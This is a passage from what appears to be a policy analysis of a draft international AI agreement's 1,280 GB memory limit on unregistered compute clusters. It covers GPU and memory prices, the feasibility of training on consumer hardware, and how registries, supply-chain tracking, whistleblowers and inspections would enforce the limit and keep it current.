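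| Hardware | Type of memory | Price | Price per GB | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 80 GB | HBM | $30,000 | $375 | $30,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | GDDR | about $8,500 | about $89 | about $17,000 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | GDDR | $1,999 | $62 | about $4,700 |
| Mac Studio, 96 GB | Unified | $5,499 | $57 | at least $39,000 |

The Mac's price covers a complete computer, while the other three need a host computer. At these prices, 1,280 GB of memory would cost $480,000 with H100s and about $80,000 with RTX 5090s.

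The RTX 5090 fits IAPS's earlier estimate well. It offers about 6.4 times as much speed per dollar as the H100 by TPP, and about 3.2 times as much at 16-bit training with 32-bit sums. The Mac Studio has the cheapest memory in the table and the most expensive computing, so it is a sensible purchase for running a large model but a wasteful one for training.

Prices have probably changed since, because memory became scarce. Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm, traces the shortage to the summer of 2025. Uncertainty about tariffs led companies to cut their memory reserves. South Korean manufacturers also stored their old production equipment instead of selling it to cheaper rivals, because they feared US retaliation if it ended up with firms close to China. Demand from AI data centres then took up much of the supply. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive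 in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) cites an estimate from the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects PC shipments to fall by about 14 percent in 2026.

PCWorld (2026) reported in March that AMD, Intel and Nvidia were also prioritizing AI hardware over gaming cards in an already tight market, and that Nvidia might release no new gaming cards that year. AMD had just launched a graphics card for AI workstations, and Intel was reportedly about to do the same. If that continues, more of the GDDR that a memory limit might exempt will be in cards sold for AI.

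Mac Studio prices give some idea of the effect on unified memory. In 2025 Apple charged $3,999 for the version with an M3 Ultra and 96 GB, or $42 per GB. The M5 Ultra version costs $57 per GB, 38 percent more, though the faster processor may account for part of the increase.

A memory shortage raises the price of cheap hardware by a larger percentage, because memory makes up a larger share of its cost. If every gigabyte became $50 more expensive, the H100's memory would go from 6.5 times the price of the Mac's to about 4 times. Consumer memory would still be much cheaper, but a buyer would save a smaller percentage by choosing it.

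The same is true of offloading. If host memory cost three times what Yuan and colleagues estimated, the extra 2.2 TB for a 250-billion-parameter model would cost between $33,000 and $79,000, still less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. A shortage may also end, so a drafter shouldn't rely on high prices to keep private buyers from acquiring large amounts of memory.

### Realistic uses

Consumer hardware is best at running models. A 512 GB Mac Studio can hold DeepSeek-V3 with 4-bit parameters. It must read about 18.5 GB for each token, so its bandwidth of 1,200 GB per second allows at most about 65 tokens per second for one user. Companies are also trying to combine smaller machines. TechSpot's *Nvidia's PAIR software turns idle home computers into a local AI cluster* (2026) describes free Nvidia software for linking computers at home. Several startups want to rent idle gaming PCs for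 running models, though Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* calls the profitability of that business unproven. Counting this hardware toward the memory limit would do little to control the use of open models, since an unregistered data-centre server can already run most of them.

Fine-tuning is realistic too. Two RTX 5090s or one RTX PRO 6000 have enough memory to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model with QLoRA, and LLMQ shows that offloading allows full fine-tuning of smaller models on a mid-range card. Such fine-tuning is the strongest reason to worry about exempting GDDR, because it takes too little compute to reach any FLOP-based threshold. But one or two cards would fall below a 1,280 GB limit even if GDDR counted toward it.

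Consumer cards can also train small models from scratch. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a set of models with about 2 billion parameters trained entirely on RTX 5090s. One cost about $4,400 to train and matched Qwen2-1.5B, a small Chinese model from 2024. The best cost about $6,900 and came close to that model's successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. These costs cover only the use of the cards. Models of this size are far below anything the draft agreement would ban.

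Mid-sized training is possible but hard to keep below the limits. At 40 percent of peak speed, 378 RTX 5090s would take a year to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The cards would cost about $756,000 at the launch price. In one building they would exceed the compute limit ten times over, so the owner would have to register them whether or not their memory counted. If the cards were spread over many sites, each at the compute limit measured by TPP, they would train at about half the speed of H100s. A developer would need about twice as many sites for the same run, along with more electricity and staff. An organisation that could afford this could usually buy data-centre chips, so gaming cards would appeal mainly to organisations that couldn't get those chips because of export controls or a chip registry.

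Frontier training on consumer hardware is unrealistic for anyone but a government or a very large company. Epoch AI compares decentralised training with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and is the largest of its kind so far. At its peak, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, which would produce about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The largest training runs use 25 times as much. Even if RTX 5090s sustained 40 percent of their peak speed, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 190,000 of them a year, and the cards alone would draw about 109 megawatts. Export controls and the compute limit should deal with a project of that size, which would be just as visible if gaming memory were exempt.

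## Enforcing the limit and keeping it up to date

To enforce a memory limit, an authority has to find out which accelerators an owner keeps together and how much memory each one has. For data-centre chips, it can get most of this from records. Records for gaming cards and desktop computers are much poorer, and a card may hold more memory than its maker installed.

### How an authority would learn a cluster's memory

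Enforcement starts with the owner's declaration. The register that Scher and colleagues propose lists each chip's location and type but not its memory, so an official would have to look up the capacity on the maker's datasheet. That works for the H100 but not for the Mac Studio, which Apple sells with anything from 96 to 512 GB. The simplest fix is to make owners declare the memory installed in each unit.

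Governments can check these declarations against manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. Under the draft's notes, governments should make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. This threshold measures speed, and MIRI left it unchanged when it added the memory test. Seven Mac Studios with 512 GB each are together slightly slower than one H100, so their sale would probably go unmonitored even though they hold nearly three times the memory limit. An equivalent threshold for memory would be 80 GB, a sixteenth of the 1,280 GB limit. That would suit chips with HBM, but if all memory counted, shops would have to report the sale of a single RTX PRO 6000.

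A registry tracks a chip after its first sale, and inspectors can compare the entries with what they find on site. The laboratory tests in the January 2026 US export rule are a precedent for checking capacity directly. But those tests take place before the chips leave the United States, and a later owner might alter some kinds of hardware.

HBM is hard to alter, because adding more would take the kind of factory that assembled the chip. GDDR is easier to alter, and workshops in China refit gaming cards with more of it. The sales record for such a card shows only how much memory it had when it left the factory, and a registry entry can become wrong even if the card is never resold or moved. A rule covering all types of memory would therefore have to require owners to report upgrades, and inspectors would have to physically examine the cards.

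Software could help enforce the limit. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test that places data in a GPU's memory and times how quickly the GPU can read it. If some of the data is in slower memory elsewhere, the reads take noticeably longer. The test needs no special security hardware, so it could work on chips already in use, but it does not provide cryptographic proof. Enforcing a limit also requires showing that a card has no more memory than its owner declared, and the test is better at showing that a card has at least a certain amount.

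Once a cluster is registered, inspectors also need to know what it is being used for. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes software that recognises training from signs such as a GPU's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on the chip.

### Two supply chains

HBM is the easier kind of memory to track. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate its production, and they have few customers. Nvidia's chief executive said in January 2026 that Nvidia was the only buyer of HBM4, the newest generation, according to The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*. After the memory is made, a packaging plant attaches it to a processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates this step for the most advanced AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory.

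An authority could therefore follow HBM from a few factories into finished chips, and follow the chips to their buyers. The draft agreement provides for this by starting its monitoring of chip production at the factories that make HBM and processors. On a smaller scale, the 2024 licence exception in US export law already requires unit counts for HBM sent to Chinese-owned packaging sites.

The same three companies also make most of the world's GDDR and ordinary memory. The main difference is who buys the products. GDDR and ordinary memory go into gaming cards, computers and servers, which shops sell to the public in huge numbers and people later resell privately. A regulator who knew exactly how much GDDR each factory made would still have little idea who had 1,280 GB of it in one room.

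Under an HBM-only rule, the authority could start from production and compare owners' declarations with makers' shipments. Under a rule on all memory, it would have to follow finished cards and computers instead, and could realistically do so only for large purchases. It would probably learn about a studio that ordered forty workstation cards from a distributor, but its records would never be complete. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis, so their fairly optimistic view of tracking new chips applies only to an HBM-only rule. A government that wants to count all memory could track chips with HBM individually and rely on mandatory declarations for everything else.

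HBM's advantage depends on the industry staying concentrated. *The Closing Window* recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep it that way. It also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing from large data centres. That would leave fewer small clusters to check, but universities and start-ups would lose the option of owning their hardware.

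### Finding undeclared clusters

Tracking new production does not help with chips companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding hidden hardware. They expect the search for hidden hardware to fail first as smaller clusters begin to matter.

They estimate that satellites cannot reliably find clusters smaller than around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment visible to satellites, while smaller sites look more and more like ordinary commercial buildings. The estimate comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a cluster just above MIRI's compute limit is about 600 times smaller than the estimated threshold. A cluster covered only by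 the memory test can be even smaller, since 17 A100s are about as fast as 5.4 H100s. Two looser proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would regulate clusters starting at about 100 and about 1,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites could not reliably find clusters of those sizes either.

An authority would therefore depend on records and on people who know about the cluster. Even a very good inventory could miss enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others and leave around a million unaccounted for. With the memory limit in place, Rahman's training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 170 clusters. If each had 16 H100s, the total would be about 2,700 chips, less than 0.3 percent of the million unaccounted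 for.

The draft agreement is inconsistent about how long the search would take. Its main text gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. For the smallest covered clusters, the appendix relies mainly on mandatory reporting, on paying owners to sell their chips or move them to monitored sites, and on police work against the black market. Two years is the more believable deadline. The appendix addresses only computing speed, so it gives no estimate for clusters that only the memory test would cover.

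### Ratings of the countermeasures

Rahman rates six measures against secret distributed training. The ratings are judgements rather than results from the simulator.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
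| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry works well against distributed training because such training is inefficient and takes more chips than training in one place. The chips could help confirm the registry's entries. A server would send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The timing can reveal that a chip has left the country, but not whether 17 chips are in the same room, so the registry would still need addresses. Rahman points out that current chips do not have this function and that manufacturers can't add it to many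 of them.

The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would give the government 180 days to make these checks compulsory for the chips it covers, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. In December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence legislation, which Congress had not yet passed. The requirement would apply to exported chips, so it would not help to find clusters of chips that never left the United States.

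**Whistleblowers.** Anyone who trains a model at hundreds of sites needs a large staff to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and every employee could report the operation. Rahman proposes a programme to reward people who report unauthorised training. It would follow the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports.

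Scher and colleagues disagree with Rahman about where whistleblowers help most. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking whether another government is hiding chips, but only somewhat useful for finding clusters at home. They differ partly because Rahman is considering a programme run by one country, which would struggle to reach insiders abroad. Under the draft agreement, all member countries would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. That should help, though people who work on a secret government project would still take a serious risk by reporting it.

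**Inspections.** The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. Visiting 170 sites at that rate would take more than eight years, so inspectors would need good leads. A bigger weakness is that each inspection needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory.

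The memory limit does not reveal any clusters by itself, but it makes the other measures more effective by forcing a developer to use more sites. Suppose that each site has a 1 percent chance of being exposed during a training run, independently of the others. With n sites, the chance that at least one is exposed is:

P = 1 − 0.99^n

The chance of discovering at least one site would be 29 percent for the 34 sites that Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run needs without a memory limit, and 82 percent for 170 sites. Real sites would share staff and suppliers, so their risks would not be independent, but more sites would still mean more ways to discover the operation. One site may also contain evidence about the others, and Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate visits across the whole suspected network.

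This benefit depends on how many extra sites the limit forces a developer to add. If a developer who offloads to host memory needs just a third more sites, the total is about 45 and the chance of exposure is only 36 percent. Offloading therefore weakens both the limit's direct effect on training and its value for detection.

### Reasons to raise or lower the number

A fixed limit of 1,280 GB allows fewer chips with each generation. An owner can keep 16 H100s without registering, but only nine H200s or four Blackwell Ultras. Memory per chip rose 3.6-fold between the H100 and the Blackwell Ultra, and after another increase of that size the limit would allow only one chip. More ordinary owners would then have to register, which is a reason to raise the limit. But 1,280 GB holds the same size of model however many chips provide it, so if the limit rose in step with the hardware, unregistered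 clusters could train larger and larger models.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, developers could soon train dangerous models without reaching the threshold at which training is banned, and could later do so on clusters too small to register. If a single consumer GPU were eventually enough, limits on hardware would no longer work. The paper classifies such progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known.

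The memory limit could fall more slowly than the compute limit. The compute needed for a compute-optimal training run grows with the square of the model's size, so if that compute falls threefold, the model and the memory it needs shrink by the square root of three, or about 1.7-fold. The table applies this to three rates of progress, the slowest of which is the rate Rahman assumes under the agreement.

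| Yearly fall in computing needed | Compute limit after one year | Memory limit after one year | Time until the memory limit halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.7 H100-equivalents | 1,045 GB | 3.4 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 H100-equivalents | 739 GB | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 0.3 H100-equivalents | 165 GB | 4 months |

In the middle case, the memory limit would be 427 GB after two years, and one Mac Studio with 512 GB would exceed it if unified memory counted. These figures assume that better algorithms do not change the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. Memory-saving training methods would be a separate reason to lower the limit. If 8 bytes per parameter became standard instead of 14, the limit would have to be about 730 GB to keep the largest model at 91 billion parameters.

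Each reduction makes enforcement harder, because the authority has to find smaller clusters and deal with more owners. *The Closing Window* treats covering smaller clusters as a fallback if a memory cap is not enough against distributed training. It also suggests having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, which Rahman rates as very ineffective, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. A memory limit can therefore gain some time, and the table suggests that how much depends mostly on whether governments can slow research on algorithms.

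### Who could change it

Under the draft agreement, a technical body would test models trained within the limits to judge whether the thresholds were still low enough. It would propose changes, which any member of the Executive Council could veto. The member countries would also review the whole agreement every three years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the computing needed to train an equally capable model would fall 27-fold between reviews, so the agreement also needs a faster way to update the thresholds.

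When waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the size of a covered cluster immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either the United States or China could end it alone. This power suits lowering the limit in an emergency. Raising the limit to spare ordinary owners would go through the normal procedure, which is reasonable because a delay would cost those owners money but would not let anyone train a dangerous model.

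An emergency reduction could expire before any additional cluster appeared in a register, because governments update their registers only every 90 days and the draft sets no deadline for declaring clusters that become covered later. The emergency procedure would work better with its own declaration deadline of a week or two. During the 30 days, the draft could require owners to declare their chips without requiring them to move the chips, since the Council might let the change lapse.

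The draft should also say that the Director-General's power extends to the memory limit, because "the size of covered compute clusters" could refer to computing speed alone. Revisions would be easier to justify if the agreement stated the limit's purpose, such as keeping unregistered clusters from training models with more than 91 billion parameters. The technical body could then recalculate the limit when training recipes changed, and the Council would have to debate the permitted model size only when new evidence emerged about which models are dangerous.
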